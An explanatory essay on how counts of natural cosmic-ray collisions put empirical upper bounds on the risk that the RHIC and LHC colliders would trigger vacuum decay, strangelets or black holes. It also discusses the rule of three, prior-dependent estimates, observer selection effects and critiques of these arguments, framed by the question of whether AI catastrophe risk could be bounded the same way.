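# Can anything bound the risk of AI catastrophe as cosmic rays bounded collider risk?

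## How did cosmic rays put a ceiling on collider risk?

A particle collider accelerates two beams of subatomic particles to nearly the speed of light and steers them into each other. Each collision packs energy into a tiny volume, new particles form from that energy, and detectors around the collision point record the debris. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, started colliding gold nuclei in 2000. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the European laboratory CERN near Geneva, started up in 2008. It mostly collides protons but sometimes lead nuclei.

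Critics of both machines warned in newspapers and in court that a collision might start something that would destroy the Earth. Physicists replied partly with theory and partly by counting the collisions that had already happened in nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have struck the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, some of them at higher energies than any collider can reach. If such collisions could wreck a planet or a star, astronomers should see the wreckage. The number of past collisions without disaster therefore puts an upper limit on the chance that a planned collision causes one. An upper limit derived this way, from observed cases in which a disaster did not happen, is an empirical ceiling.

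The question for artificial intelligence is whether anything can bound the risk of catastrophe in the same way. An AI catastrophe here means human extinction, permanent loss of human control, or mass death, caused by AI or with its help. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate a rate. Physicists had no record of planets destroyed by colliders either, but they still calculated an upper limit on the risk, in steps simple enough to check by hand.

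### What people feared

Vacuum decay is a hypothetical change of empty space into a lower-energy state. Physicists treat the vacuum as a state of the fields that fill space, and nothing guarantees that it is the state with the least energy. Okun (2001), in *Spacetime and vacuum as seen from Moscow*, recalls working out the consequences with Igor Kobzarev and Mikhail Voloshin in 1974. The decay begins when a small bubble of the lower state appears by quantum tunnelling. The interior of the bubble releases energy in proportion to its volume, and the wall costs energy in proportion to its area, so the two balance at only one size:

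(4π/3)R³ε = 4πR²σ, which gives R = 3σ/ε

Here ε is the energy released per unit volume and σ is the wall's energy per unit area. From then on the bubble grows at close to the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches. The worry about colliders was that a violent enough collision might create a bubble that would otherwise take far longer than the age of the universe to appear. Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, notes that current best-fit values for the Higgs boson and the top quark point to a vacuum that can decay in this way, although the uncertainties still allow a stable one.

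Ordinary nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, up and down. A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that also contains a large share of a heavier kind, the strange quark. If such lumps were more stable than ordinary nuclei, one of them might convert the matter it touched and keep growing until it had consumed the planet. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, 1999) lists what would have to be true for this to happen at a collider. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk without outside pressure. Very small lumps of it would have to last long enough to matter, and a collision of heavy nuclei would have to be able to make one. The lump would also need a negative electric charge, because a positive charge would repel nuclei. The four physicists thought each condition unlikely and knew of no plausible reason to expect the last two.

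Microscopic black holes became the main public fear about the LHC. Under general relativity, the LHC cannot make them, because two colliding protons carry only about as much energy as two colliding mosquitoes and gravity between particles is far too weak. In some speculative theories, extra dimensions of space make gravity strong at very short distances, and the LHC might then produce tiny black holes. These should evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation. The fear is that one would fail to evaporate, come to rest inside the Earth, and swallow matter fast enough to be dangerous. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) finds that with seven or more dimensions in total, such a black hole would take billions of years to harm the Earth. With five or six, it would grow faster, but black holes made by cosmic rays would then already have destroyed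 dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Ellis and colleagues wrote as the LHC Safety Assessment Group, which CERN had commissioned to update a safety study of 2003.

### From a clean record to a number

Suppose that a disaster has the same unknown chance p on every trial, where a trial is one occasion on which the disaster could have happened, such as one particle collision or one release of an AI model. The chance that N independent trials all pass off safely is (1 − p)^N. If p is large, a long clean record would be a remarkable piece of luck. To get an upper limit with 95% confidence, look for the value of p at which the clean record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

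(1 − p)^N = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives N ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So

p ≈ 3/N

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it is routinely used in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths and sometimes no complications. After 300 operations without a given injury, a surgeon can claim with 95% confidence only that the risk is below 1%. The approximation works well for more than about 30 trials. With ten trials it gives 30%, while the exact answer is 26%.

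The 3 comes from choosing 95% confidence. It would be 4.6 for 99% confidence and 1 for 63%.

A limit on a single trial is rarely what anyone needs. A collider laboratory plans a programme of n trials, often an enormous n, and wants to know the risk of the whole programme. If each trial has a chance of at most 3/N, the expected number of disasters over the programme is at most

3n/N

When this is small, it is also approximately the ceiling on the probability of at least one disaster. (The exact ceiling is 1 − 0.05^(n/N), which stays below 1 however large n gets.) The ceiling depends only on N/n, the ratio of past safe trials to planned ones, so a million safe trials tightly limit the risk of running one more but barely limit the risk of running a million more. If a laboratory plans as many trials as have already passed safely, the exact ceiling is 95%. With ten times as many past trials as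 planned ones it is 26%, with a hundred times as many it is 3%, and with a million times as many it is three in a million.

We can therefore count whole programmes instead of single trials. If past events amount to K complete programmes, the ceiling on the risk from the next one is 3/K. The physicists who assessed the LHC counted this way.

This argument requires more than statistics. The past trials must be numerous and independent, and they must involve the same mechanism as the planned ones at equal or greater strength. Observers must be able to see a failure, and a trusted theory must link the past trials to the planned ones.

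### Why a ceiling is not an estimate

A ceiling of 1% is compatible with a true probability of 0.9%, one in a trillion, or exactly zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives numerical examples of the errors people make when they treat the ceiling as the probability itself.

Their main example concerns a contrast agent, a substance given to patients before a scan. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent is given to 167 patients, and none reacts. The rule of three gives a ceiling of 3/167, or 1.8%, on the new agent's risk. This ceiling is valid, but it is twelve times the known risk of the old agent because so few patients have received the new one, and it doesn't imply that the new agent is twelve times as dangerous.

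To estimate the risk, Winkler and colleagues need a prior, a probability distribution describing what one believed about the risk before seeing the new data. They suppose that a doctor would expect the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, and would give a 95% chance that it is less than five times as risky. After 167 patients without a reaction, that prior gives an estimated risk of 0.022%. The ceiling calculated from the same patients is about eighty times higher.

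Treating a ceiling as the actual rate can also do harm when it looks cautious. The newborn daughter of one of the three statisticians was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three puts the rate of false alarms below 3/13,000. Using that ceiling as the actual rate gives a 1.8% chance that the child has the disorder, while the statisticians' best estimate of the rate, one in 14,000, gives 5.3%. Overstating the false-alarm rate therefore understates the child's risk. Drug regulators face a milder version of the problem. They tell companies to use the rule of three for side effects that never appeared in trials, but *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the result can make some unseen side effects look more common than they are.

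A ceiling is sometimes more useful than an estimate, because an estimate based on zero events depends mostly on the prior. Winkler and colleagues try several priors that statisticians regard as neutral, and the 95% limit for the contrast agent ranges from practically zero to 1.8%, depending on the prior. The doctor could at least borrow a rate from the old agent, but there is no comparable rate for a collision that destroys the Earth. Two physicists who disagree about whether strangelets exist will start from priors that differ by many orders of magnitude. Someone who thinks the disaster impossible and someone who fears it can still both accept the ceiling of 3n/N, provided they agree on what counts as a trial.

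### Counting cosmic rays for the LHC

The first step is to find out which cosmic rays count. Total energy is the wrong measure: as Jaffe and colleagues remark, by that standard a baseball player who hits a fastball is running a more dangerous experiment than any collider. The relevant quantity is the centre-of-mass energy, the energy in a collision that is available to make new particles. (Physicists measure it in electronvolts, eV. A GeV is a billion of them and a TeV is a trillion.)

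In the LHC two protons of 7 TeV each meet head-on. Their momenta cancel, and all 14 TeV are available. A cosmic ray instead strikes a proton that is standing still, in the atmosphere or in the ground. Momentum has to go somewhere, so the debris keeps flying forward, and most of the energy goes into that forward motion. For a projectile of energy E and a target of mass m, with the mass in units of energy, relativity gives E_cm² ≈ 2mE, or

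E = E_cm²/2m

The mass of a proton is 0.938 GeV and the LHC's centre-of-mass energy is 14,000 GeV, so E is 14,000² divided by 1.876, or about 10⁸ GeV (10¹⁷ eV). A cosmic-ray proton therefore needs roughly 7,500 times the energy of an LHC collision to produce an equivalent collision with a stationary proton. The most energetic cosmic rays on record reach about 10²⁰ eV, which by the same formula corresponds to a centre-of-mass energy of some 430 TeV, about thirty times the LHC's.

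To estimate the number of hits, Ellis and colleagues start with the measured flux of cosmic rays at or above 10¹⁷ eV, about 5×10⁻¹⁴ per square centimetre per second. At that rate, a single square centimetre is hit about once every 600,000 years. But the Earth's surface covers about 5×10¹⁸ square centimetres, so the whole planet takes about 250,000 hits a second. Over the Earth's 4.5 billion years, that adds up to more than 3×10²² hits.

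At its design rate, the LHC produces about a billion proton collisions a second in each of its two main detectors, for about ten million seconds a year. Over the planned life of the experiments, that comes to about 10¹⁷ collisions per detector. Dividing the number of cosmic rays that have hit the Earth by the total for both detectors, and rounding down, gives the equivalent of about a hundred thousand complete LHC programmes. CERN's *Safety of the LHC*, a summary for the public, puts the figure at about a million. These are order-of-magnitude counts, so the first digit of each is unreliable.

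The Sun has a hundred times the Earth's radius and therefore ten thousand times its surface area, so cosmic-ray collisions there amount to a billion LHC programmes. The Milky Way has about 10¹¹ stars of similar size, and the visible universe has about 10¹¹ similar galaxies. From these figures, Ellis and colleagues estimate that the equivalent of about 10³¹ LHC programmes has taken place since the universe began, with about 3×10¹³ more every second.

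According to a note in the paper, the count assumes that the cosmic rays are protons. If they were all heavier nuclei with A protons and neutrons each (56 for iron), the count would fall by a factor of about A. A nucleus shares its energy among its A constituents, so it needs A times as much energy as a proton to reach the same energy per constituent. The number of cosmic rays above a given energy falls roughly as the inverse square of that energy, so the number that qualify drops by a factor of about A², but each one brings A constituents to the collision.

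Ellis and colleagues do not convert their counts into probabilities. The rule of three does it in one step, here with and without the correction for iron:

| Target | LHC programmes so far | 95% ceiling on one more programme | Ceiling if all the cosmic rays were iron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10⁵ | 3×10⁻⁵ | 2×10⁻³ |
| Sun | 10⁹ | 3×10⁻⁹ | 2×10⁻⁷ |
| Stars of the visible universe | 10³¹ | 3×10⁻³¹ | 2×10⁻²⁹ |

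The Earth's survival, in the first row, is the best-known version of the argument, but on its own it only limits the chance that the LHC destroys the planet to one in 33,000. With a population of eight billion, a risk at that limit would mean an expected loss of about 240,000 lives. If the cosmic rays were iron, the limit would rise to about one in 600. No safety authority would license a machine if these were the only limits on its risk. The stronger reassurance comes from the other rows, especially the stars, and so depends on the claim that astronomers would notice if stars were being destroyed.

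Which objects' survival counts as evidence of safety depends on the disaster. A heavy new particle from a cosmic-ray collision moves much faster than one from a collider and might pass straight through the Earth, so for neutral black holes the physicists used white dwarfs and neutron stars. For strangelets, they relied mainly on the Moon. Vacuum decay is the simplest case because the evidence is the survival of the whole visible universe.

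### RHIC and the vacuum

Okun worried about colliders soon after the work of 1974, but reassured himself that all possible collisions must already have happened in the early universe. The man he told this to objected that nobody had collided two lead nuclei. The objection was fair, because lead nuclei are fragile and rare, and a history of proton collisions without disaster does not automatically show that lead collisions are safe.

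In 1983, Piet Hut and Martin Rees put numbers on the reassurance in a *Nature* article, *How stable is our vacuum?* A bubble of new vacuum spreads at almost the speed of light, so one that had formed anywhere in our past light cone, the region of space and time from which light could have reached us by now, would already have destroyed us. Every collision in that region therefore counts as a trial, and the argument doesn't need the Moon or neutron stars. The trials include collisions between two cosmic rays in empty space, which are very rare, but when they are head-on the momenta cancel, as in a collider. According to Hut's *Vacuum Stability*, cosmic rays that hit the atmosphere reach about 1,000 TeV in the centre of mass, whereas a collision in space between two of the most energetic can reach 10⁸ TeV.

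Mack and McNees (2018), in *Bounds on extra dimensions from micro black holes*, recalculate the number of collisions between cosmic rays at these extreme energies. If there are ρ such cosmic rays per unit of volume and each presents a target of area σ, each collides at a rate ρσc, where c is the speed of light. About ρ²σc collisions therefore occur per unit of volume per unit of time. Multiplying this by the volume of the past light cone and by its duration, about ten billion years, gives roughly 8×10⁵ collisions. The calculation assumes that these cosmic rays fill the universe evenly, which nobody can check directly because their origin is uncertain.

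The 1983 article dealt with elementary particles, so it did not address the objection about lead. Hut did so in a talk at Brookhaven that year, published in 1984, by extending the count to heavy nuclei. Jaffe and colleagues updated his count for RHIC, estimating that about 10⁴⁷ collisions between iron nuclei, at energies above 100 GeV per proton or neutron, have taken place in our past light cone. RHIC would make about 2×10¹¹ collisions in ten years at full strength. Dividing the second figure by the first, they concluded that the probability of vacuum decay at RHIC is below 2×10⁻³⁶.

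They needed the cosmic-ray count more for the vacuum than for the other risks. They conceded that theory alone could hardly give an unequivocal bound there, because too little was known about the forces at higher energies. For strangelets, they considered the theoretical arguments sufficient and the cosmic-ray evidence a supplement.

The ceiling of 2×10⁻³⁶ was calculated as n/N, which gives only 63% confidence. If the chance of disaster per collision were exactly 1/N, the chance of N collisions without a disaster would be (1 − 1/N)^N, or about e⁻¹, which is 37%. Raising the confidence to 95% requires a ceiling of about 3n/N, or 6×10⁻³⁶.

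This slip makes no practical difference when the margin is thirty-six orders of magnitude, since requiring 99.9999% confidence raises the bound on the risk only 14-fold. It can matter when the margin is thin. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent identified it in the RHIC debate over strangelets. He showed that, on the most conservative version of the lunar calculation, a one in 10,000 chance that RHIC would cause a catastrophe was consistent with a 37% chance that the Moon would have survived until now. The physicists had shown that a probability of catastrophe close to one was absurd, but they had not ruled out a small probability, which is still worrying when the Earth is at stake.

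A larger correction is needed because the figure of 2×10⁻³⁶ is for iron, and RHIC collides gold. Nuclei as heavy as gold are about 100,000 times rarer than iron among cosmic rays, and a gold-gold collision needs two of them, so the number of collisions drops by a factor of 10¹⁰. Jaffe and colleagues give the resulting bound as 2×10⁻²⁶. Their general formula also contains a factor for the mass of the nucleus, (56/A)^2.7, which they seem to have left out here. Including it loosens the bound about thirtyfold, to 6×10⁻²⁵. That is eleven orders of magnitude weaker than the figure in their introduction, but the risk it allows is still negligible.

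The number of natural precedents also falls as the energy rises. In the same formula, it is inversely proportional to the energy raised to the power 3.4, so a machine with twice the energy has about a tenth as many. The 8×10⁵ past collisions at 10⁸ TeV give a ceiling of about four in a million on the risk from a single collision, which is not obviously negligible when the stake is the universe. Jaffe and colleagues say that even these collisions have been frequent enough to be considered safe. But if an imaginary machine made 2×10¹¹ of them, as many as RHIC makes at its own energy, they would outnumber the past ones by 250,000 to one, and the past collisions would give no useful ceiling on its total risk. No such machine is in prospect, and the LHC's energy is lower by a factor of seven million.

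Strumia has since argued that the estimated number of natural collisions at these energies is far too low. Cosmic rays gain their energy in relatively compact places, such as magnetars and the cores of active galaxies, where they collide much more often than in open space. By this argument, the true number is probably tens of orders of magnitude higher, which lowers the ceiling on collider risk accordingly.

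For decay through the Higgs field, at least, the theoretical part of Strumia's paper also gives an idea of the probability itself, which was missing in 1999. To start the decay, a collision would have to produce about a thousand Higgs bosons in the same place. The probability that two colliding particles do this shrinks exponentially with the number of bosons, to something like e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which is a decimal point followed by more than four hundred zeros. If the calculation is right, the ceiling of 10⁻³⁶ was correct but far above the actual risk. Strumia also finds that natural collisions of many particles at once, which could avoid this suppression, have never occurred. Cosmic rays therefore give no assurance about a far-future machine that focused a thousand Higgs bosons on a single point.

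## What did the cosmic-ray argument have to assume?

A count of past collisions bounds the risk from a collider only if those collisions could have caused the same disaster and somebody would have noticed. Between 1999 and 2008, critics found several ways either condition might fail. Physicists responded by taking their evidence from the Moon instead of the Earth, then from exploding stars, and then from white dwarfs and neutron stars, the dense remains of dead stars. The five conditions for an empirical ceiling come from these changes.

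### Iron on the Moon, gold at Brookhaven

Earlier colliders had collided single particles at higher energies than RHIC would, but RHIC would collide many more at once. A head-on collision between two gold nuclei involves hundreds of quarks, and a strangelet needs many quarks. For this disaster, only a collision between two heavy nuclei counts as a trial. The Earth is a poor place to look for such collisions, because cosmic rays hit the light nuclei of the air first. The Moon is a better place because it has no air and iron makes up at least 1.2% of the atoms in its soil, based on the lowest measurement from six Apollo landing sites.

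Jaffe and colleagues calculated that fast iron nuclei hit iron nuclei on the lunar surface about 6×10¹⁰ times a second. The Moon has therefore survived roughly 10²⁸ such collisions over five billion years, compared with the 2×10¹¹ that RHIC would make in ten years.

The margin shrinks once one asks what happens to a strangelet after the collision. A cosmic ray hits a nucleus that is standing still, so the products fly on into the ground. Before a strangelet could start to consume the Moon it would have to slow down, and on the way it might hit other nuclei and break apart. For a representative dangerous strangelet, with about twenty times the mass of a proton and one unit of negative charge, the physicists estimated the chance of survival as

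P = exp[−350(γ − 1)], where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

Here v is the strangelet's starting speed and c is the speed of light. About 17% of strangelets survive at a tenth of the speed of light, fewer than one in a thousand at a fifth, and practically none at half. In a collider, the two nuclei meet head-on with equal momentum, so a strangelet could start nearly at rest.

The number of lunar strangelets that would start slowly enough depends on the spread of their speeds, which nobody has measured because nobody has seen a strangelet. Jaffe and colleagues tried four versions of a plausible spread and used the worst, which meant dividing the lunar count by a million. They then calculated the ceiling for different choices of which collisions to count. In the table, "gold" means any nucleus with more than 70 protons, and the lower energy is that of the AGS, an older accelerator at Brookhaven.

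| Lunar collisions counted | Number in five billion years | Number after break-up losses | Ceiling on RHIC's whole programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, AGS energy | 10²⁸ | 10²² | 2×10⁻¹¹ |
| "Gold" on iron, AGS energy | 10²³ | 10¹⁷ | 2×10⁻⁶ |
| Iron on iron, RHIC energy | 2×10²² | 2×10¹⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| "Gold" on iron, RHIC energy | 2×10¹⁷ | 2×10¹¹ | 1 |
| "Gold" on "gold" | too few to help | – | none |

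(The small ceilings are again plain ratios of planned to past collisions, so 95% confidence requires about three times as much.)

RHIC collides gold with gold, so the bottom row matches it best. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, pointed out that the lunar limit disappears there if gold makes dangerous strangelets and iron doesn't, without any unusual assumption about speeds. The Moon's five-billion-year survival supports anything from a limit of 2×10⁻¹¹ to no limit at all, depending on which nuclei one accepts as equivalent.

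An empirical ceiling therefore requires that the past trials could have caused the disaster by **the same mechanism** that might operate in the planned ones. Counting more collisions cannot establish this. Kent's other example is a strangelet with a positive charge. It would be harmless on the Moon because its charge would keep other nuclei away, but deep inside the Sun the pressure would overcome that repulsion, and a runaway reaction might follow. The Moon's survival is no evidence about this case. Kent suggests it could arise if engineers reused contaminated detector parts in a spacecraft bound for the Sun.

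The trials must also have had **equal or greater strength**. For most of the feared effects, that means at least as much energy, but strangelets may be an exception. Jaffe and colleagues expected strangelets to form less easily at higher energies, because they are cold, weakly bound lumps and nuclear collisions are extremely hot, so they took the top row of the table most seriously. If strangelets instead form more easily at higher energies, most of the 10²⁸ collisions in that row were too weak to count, and the best ceiling from iron is the 10⁻⁵ in the third row.

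A ceiling needs **many independent trials**, and each requirement for a closer match reduces the number that count. The lunar record begins with about 8×10²⁹ fast iron nuclei hitting the surface. By the fourth row, only 2×10¹¹ usable collisions remain, exactly as many as RHIC planned, and the ceiling is useless. Independence is less of a problem in physics because one collision doesn't influence the next, but a fault shared by all the trials would still invalidate them all.

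### A worst case, and the supernovae

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, three physicists who assessed RHIC at about the same time, looked for such a fault. They supposed that strangelets form only when very heavy nuclei collide, only at RHIC's energy or above, and only at rest relative to the centre of the collision. All of these strangelets would survive at RHIC, but none would survive on the Moon, where the centre of an equivalent collision moves at 99.995% of the speed of light. Jaffe and colleagues called this pattern of speeds bizarre but agreed that anyone who accepts it gets no useful limit from the Moon.

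The three physicists then based the argument on stars instead of the Moon. They considered the rare collisions in space in which the momenta of two cosmic rays nearly cancel. A strangelet made in such a collision would drift until a cloud of gas swept it up and formed a star. It would then convert the star, causing an explosion resembling a supernova.

For gold-like nuclei at RHIC's energy, such collisions happen about 10⁻⁵⁸ times per cubic centimetre per second, or about 10⁻⁴¹ times per cubic centimetre over the galaxy's ten-billion-year life. A typical star forms from the gas in about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimetres, so it contains the products of about 10¹⁶ collisions. If each collision has a chance p of making a dangerous strangelet, a fraction 10¹⁶p of stars should blow up. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy per thousand years. Even if strangelets caused all of them, fewer than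 about one star in a thousand could have blown up this way. So p is below about 10⁻¹⁹, and multiplying by RHIC's 2×10¹¹ collisions puts the chance that RHIC makes a dangerous strangelet below about 2×10⁻⁸.

The calculation allows for the fact that stars do explode by attributing every explosion to strangelets. It needs only **visible failure**, meaning that someone would have seen the result if the disaster had happened. The ceiling is weaker for disasters that are harder to see. If strangelets consumed a star slowly over many millions of years, the star would merely shine more brightly than it should. For that kind of disaster, Dar and his colleagues could claim only a weaker ceiling of 2×10⁻⁶.

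Their argument also assumed that a strangelet lasts for the millions of years before a star forms around it. If it decayed after a second, one made in space would be gone long before any star could collect it, but one made at RHIC would have time to stop in the surrounding material and start growing. Even a ten-millionth of a second would be enough for that. The supernova limit would then fail, but the lunar limit would not, because a strangelet on the Moon also stops quickly. Both limits fail only if two unlikely assumptions are true together. Nobody could rule out that combination by observation, and Jaffe and colleagues conceded that no wholly empirical limit was completely satisfactory.

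Kent found further gaps. A strangelet in space would absorb mostly hydrogen, which might turn it into something harmless, even if it would grow by absorbing the heavier nuclei in the Earth. Decays might also accelerate the strangelet in space back to speeds at which it breaks apart. The figure of 2×10⁻⁸ also depends heavily on the speed at which strangelets break up, which the three physicists had guessed by analogy with ordinary nuclei.

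### No ceiling from data alone

Kent concluded that observations alone never establish a bound on the risk. A bound also needs assumptions, such as that lunar iron stands in for gold or that strangelets outlive the gas clouds, and it can be no more certain than they are. To say that the risk is below 2×10⁻¹¹, one needs the chance that any of these assumptions is false to be about that small. Physicists rarely need such confidence, because in ordinary research they drop an idea that has a 1% chance of being right, and nobody suffers if they drop it wrongly.

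A ceiling thus needs **a trusted theory** that links the past trials to the planned ones. Jaffe and colleagues accepted that their cosmic-ray limits depended on theory, and answered that theory was carrying the case anyway. They estimated directly how many strangelets RHIC would make if strangelets form as ordinary light nuclei do, by particles clumping together. A deuteron, which is one proton bound to one neutron, appears about once per collision. Data from the AGS show that each extra proton or neutron in the clump makes it about fifty times rarer. The physicists took a further factor of five for each strange quark. A dangerous strangelet of the size they considered needs eighteen more particles than a deuteron and 22 strange quarks:

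0.02¹⁸ × 0.2²² ≈ 10⁻⁴⁶

At that rate, RHIC's whole programme has a 2×10⁻³⁵ chance of making a strangelet. They considered even this a generous overestimate, and the strangelet would still have to be stable and negatively charged to be dangerous. They also noted that a loophole in the cosmic-ray argument does not make a strangelet more likely.

That is a good answer about RHIC, but it makes the cosmic rays less important than their publicity suggested. Someone who trusts the calculation of 10⁻⁴⁶ hardly needs the evidence from the Moon. That evidence can still help someone who doubts the calculation, because judging that two collisions are alike takes much less theory than predicting what either will produce. The main dispute was whether gold is similar enough to iron for this comparison.

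According to *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Jaffe and colleagues first described ceilings of about 10⁻⁴ and 2×10⁻⁵ as leaving a comfortable margin of error. After Kent objected, they withdrew this and said they were not trying to decide what risk would be acceptable. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. But their ceiling was 2×10⁻⁸ for a ten-year programme. Over fifty million such programmes, the ceiling on the total risk is 1, which does not rule out near-certain destruction. Even for a single programme, a risk at their ceiling would mean 120 expected deaths in a population of six billion. Kent argued that consistency with the rules for radiation hazards would require an extinction risk below about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, even without counting future generations.

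In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, Kent (2026) says CERN scientists in the strangelet debate were naive to argue that an experiment is safe enough if its risk is provably small, or no worse than natural extinction risks. He recalls that colleagues resisted even the elementary point that a risk should count in proportion to the damage. He thinks such arguments would meet much stronger opposition today because of research centres on existential risk. He objects to calling an experiment safe just because its risk is small, a judgement that cosmic-ray data can't justify. His objection doesn't affect the physics of strangelets, and he doesn't want every speculative danger to halt research.

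### Black holes that would not stay

The difference in momentum weakened the simple argument more for black holes. A cosmic ray needs about 10¹⁷ eV to make a black hole of 14 TeV, the heaviest that the LHC could produce, and the black hole keeps nearly all of that energy as forward motion. A charged black hole loses energy to the matter it crosses. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical Implications of Hypothetical Stable TeV-Scale Black Holes*, calculated that the Earth would stop charged black holes of up to about 7 TeV and the Sun would stop heavier ones. Both have survived, which is good evidence that stable charged black holes are harmless.

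A neutral black hole made by a cosmic ray would interact only through gravity. It would hit something about once on its way through the Earth, and it would pass through the Sun as well. Cosmic rays could therefore have struck the Earth for billions of years without a single neutral black hole stopping inside it. At the LHC, however, two protons meet head-on, so a few black holes might move slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to hold them.

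Giddings and Mangano thought a stable, neutral black hole very implausible. Most black holes would start out charged, because they form from charged quarks, and the process by which they would lose their charge rests on the same quantum principles as the Hawking radiation that should destroy them. Giddings and Mangano nevertheless assumed that a black hole would lose its charge and survive. They then chose white dwarfs and neutron stars as targets dense enough to stop it.

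A black hole inside a white dwarf may not grow at the same rate as one inside the Earth. To be safe, the cosmic-ray argument assumes the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible growth in the star. The main unknown is the distance below which extra dimensions make gravity stronger than usual. If that distance is under about 200 ångströms (an atom is roughly one ångström across), even the fastest growth is too slow to harm the Earth before the Sun dies. If it is over about 15 ångströms, even the slowest growth would have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers know to be more than a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so no distance puts the Earth in danger while leaving the white dwarfs intact.

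Their results for particular theories follow the same pattern. With six dimensions in total, a trapped black hole might consume the Earth in tens of thousands of years, but it would consume an ordinary white dwarf in only a few thousand. With seven, it would take at least six billion years to consume the Earth, but would consume a white dwarf as heavy as the Sun within 80 million. With eight or more, it would take about 100 billion years to consume the Earth, but could consume a neutron star in about ten million.

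The neutron-star argument also had a gap, because the stars' magnetic fields sap the energy of incoming cosmic rays, so too few strike the surface with enough energy to make black holes. Giddings and Mangano therefore considered neutron stars that orbit close to another star. A cosmic ray can hit the companion and make a neutral black hole, which then flies into the neutron star unaffected by the field. Over a billion years, the companion provides the equivalent of about two million years of full exposure. If only 10% of the cosmic rays are protons, about five black holes of 14 TeV should arrive per million years of exposure, or ten in all. The chance that none has arrived is then e⁻¹⁰, about one in 20,000, for a single pair of stars, and astronomers know of many such pairs.

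The theory of how black holes grow is also easier to trust than the theory of strangelets. To grow dangerously, a black hole must draw in matter from distances far larger than itself. At those distances only its gravity matters, so physicists don't need to know what happens inside it, and they have tested the relevant mechanics thoroughly.

Legal scholar Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, is less impressed. He reads the history as a series of confident assurances, each replaced after it failed. In 1999, physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001, two teams showed that under certain assumptions the LHC could. CERN's 2003 safety report relied on Hawking radiation, which a pioneer of the theory questioned the next year. Giddings and Mangano's paper followed in 2008. Johnson adds that all five members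 of the LHC Safety Assessment Group came from CERN's theory division. He also finds the reliance on Hawking radiation circular, because nobody has confirmed it by experiment and the LHC was one of the machines that might do so.

His history gives good reason to doubt that such assurances will last. It counts for less against the 2008 argument, which assumes that Hawking radiation doesn't occur and so doesn't share its predecessor's weakness. Critics would have to find a new fault, which the astrophysicist Rainer Plaga claimed to have done. Johnson reports that Giddings and Mangano answered some of Plaga's points but not all.

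Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for the chance that a safety argument is itself wrong. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose that a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The total risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the published figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the report is flawed. Physicists make mistakes far more often than 3 times in 10³¹, so an argument that puts a ceiling of 3×10⁻³¹ on the LHC's risk can't justify that much confidence. A second, independent argument helps because both would have to be wrong.

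### Why survival alone proves little

White dwarfs are also better evidence than the Earth because nobody lives on them. If a cosmic ray had destroyed the Earth, nobody would be here to record it. Anyone who checks the history of their own planet will find that it has survived, however dangerous the universe is. This selection effect undermines the rule of three for the Earth, because the rule treats a clean record as evidence that the risk is low.

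To illustrate the problem, *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) describes a universe in which vacuum decay sterilises a typical region every 10,000 years. The few survivors would look back on billions of years without a catastrophe, just as we do, and might expect billions more.

For strangelets and black holes, other planets and stars provide evidence that answers the objection that we could only ever observe our own survival. All the planets from Mercury to Neptune have kept their normal form for 4.6 billion years, and astronomers see stars more than ten billion years old. Vacuum decay allows no such check, because the bubble would reach us almost as soon as we could see it. The estimate of 10⁴⁷ collisions in our past light cone, which gave a very low upper bound on the risk from RHIC, used human survival as its evidence, so the objection applies to it in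 full.

Tegmark and Bostrom repaired it with the date of the Earth's formation. Suppose that a region of space suffers a sterilising event once every τ years on average. The chance that it is still intact when a planet forms, at time t after the Big Bang, is e^(−t/τ). If habitable planets form at a rate f(t), the formation dates that surviving observers find for their own planets should follow

f*(t) ∝ f(t) e^(−t/τ)

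The time observers take to evolve does not affect the result, because it contributes the same factor whatever a planet's formation date. If τ, the average time between sterilising events, is short, nearly all observers live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed late, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Comparing this date with a model of planet formation excludes any τ below 2.5 billion years with 95% confidence, and any below 1.1 billion with 99.9%, so sterilising events happen less than once in a billion years on average.

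The correction weakens the limit surprisingly little. If survival counted as ordinary evidence, 13.7 billion years without a decay would imply, by the rule of three, that τ is at least 4.6 billion years. The corrected 95% limit is a little over half of that, though it depends on the model of planet formation and on treating humans as typical observers.

Tegmark and Bostrom extend the limit from nature to colliders using the Brookhaven report's statement that nature triggers such disasters at least a thousand times as often as accelerators would. Dividing the natural limit of one event in 10⁹ years by 10³ gives a risk from accelerators of under 10⁻¹² a year. The factor of a thousand is very cautious. The count of gold collisions by Jaffe and colleagues implies a yearly ratio for RHIC nearer 10¹⁵, which would lower the ceiling to something like 10⁻²⁴ a year.
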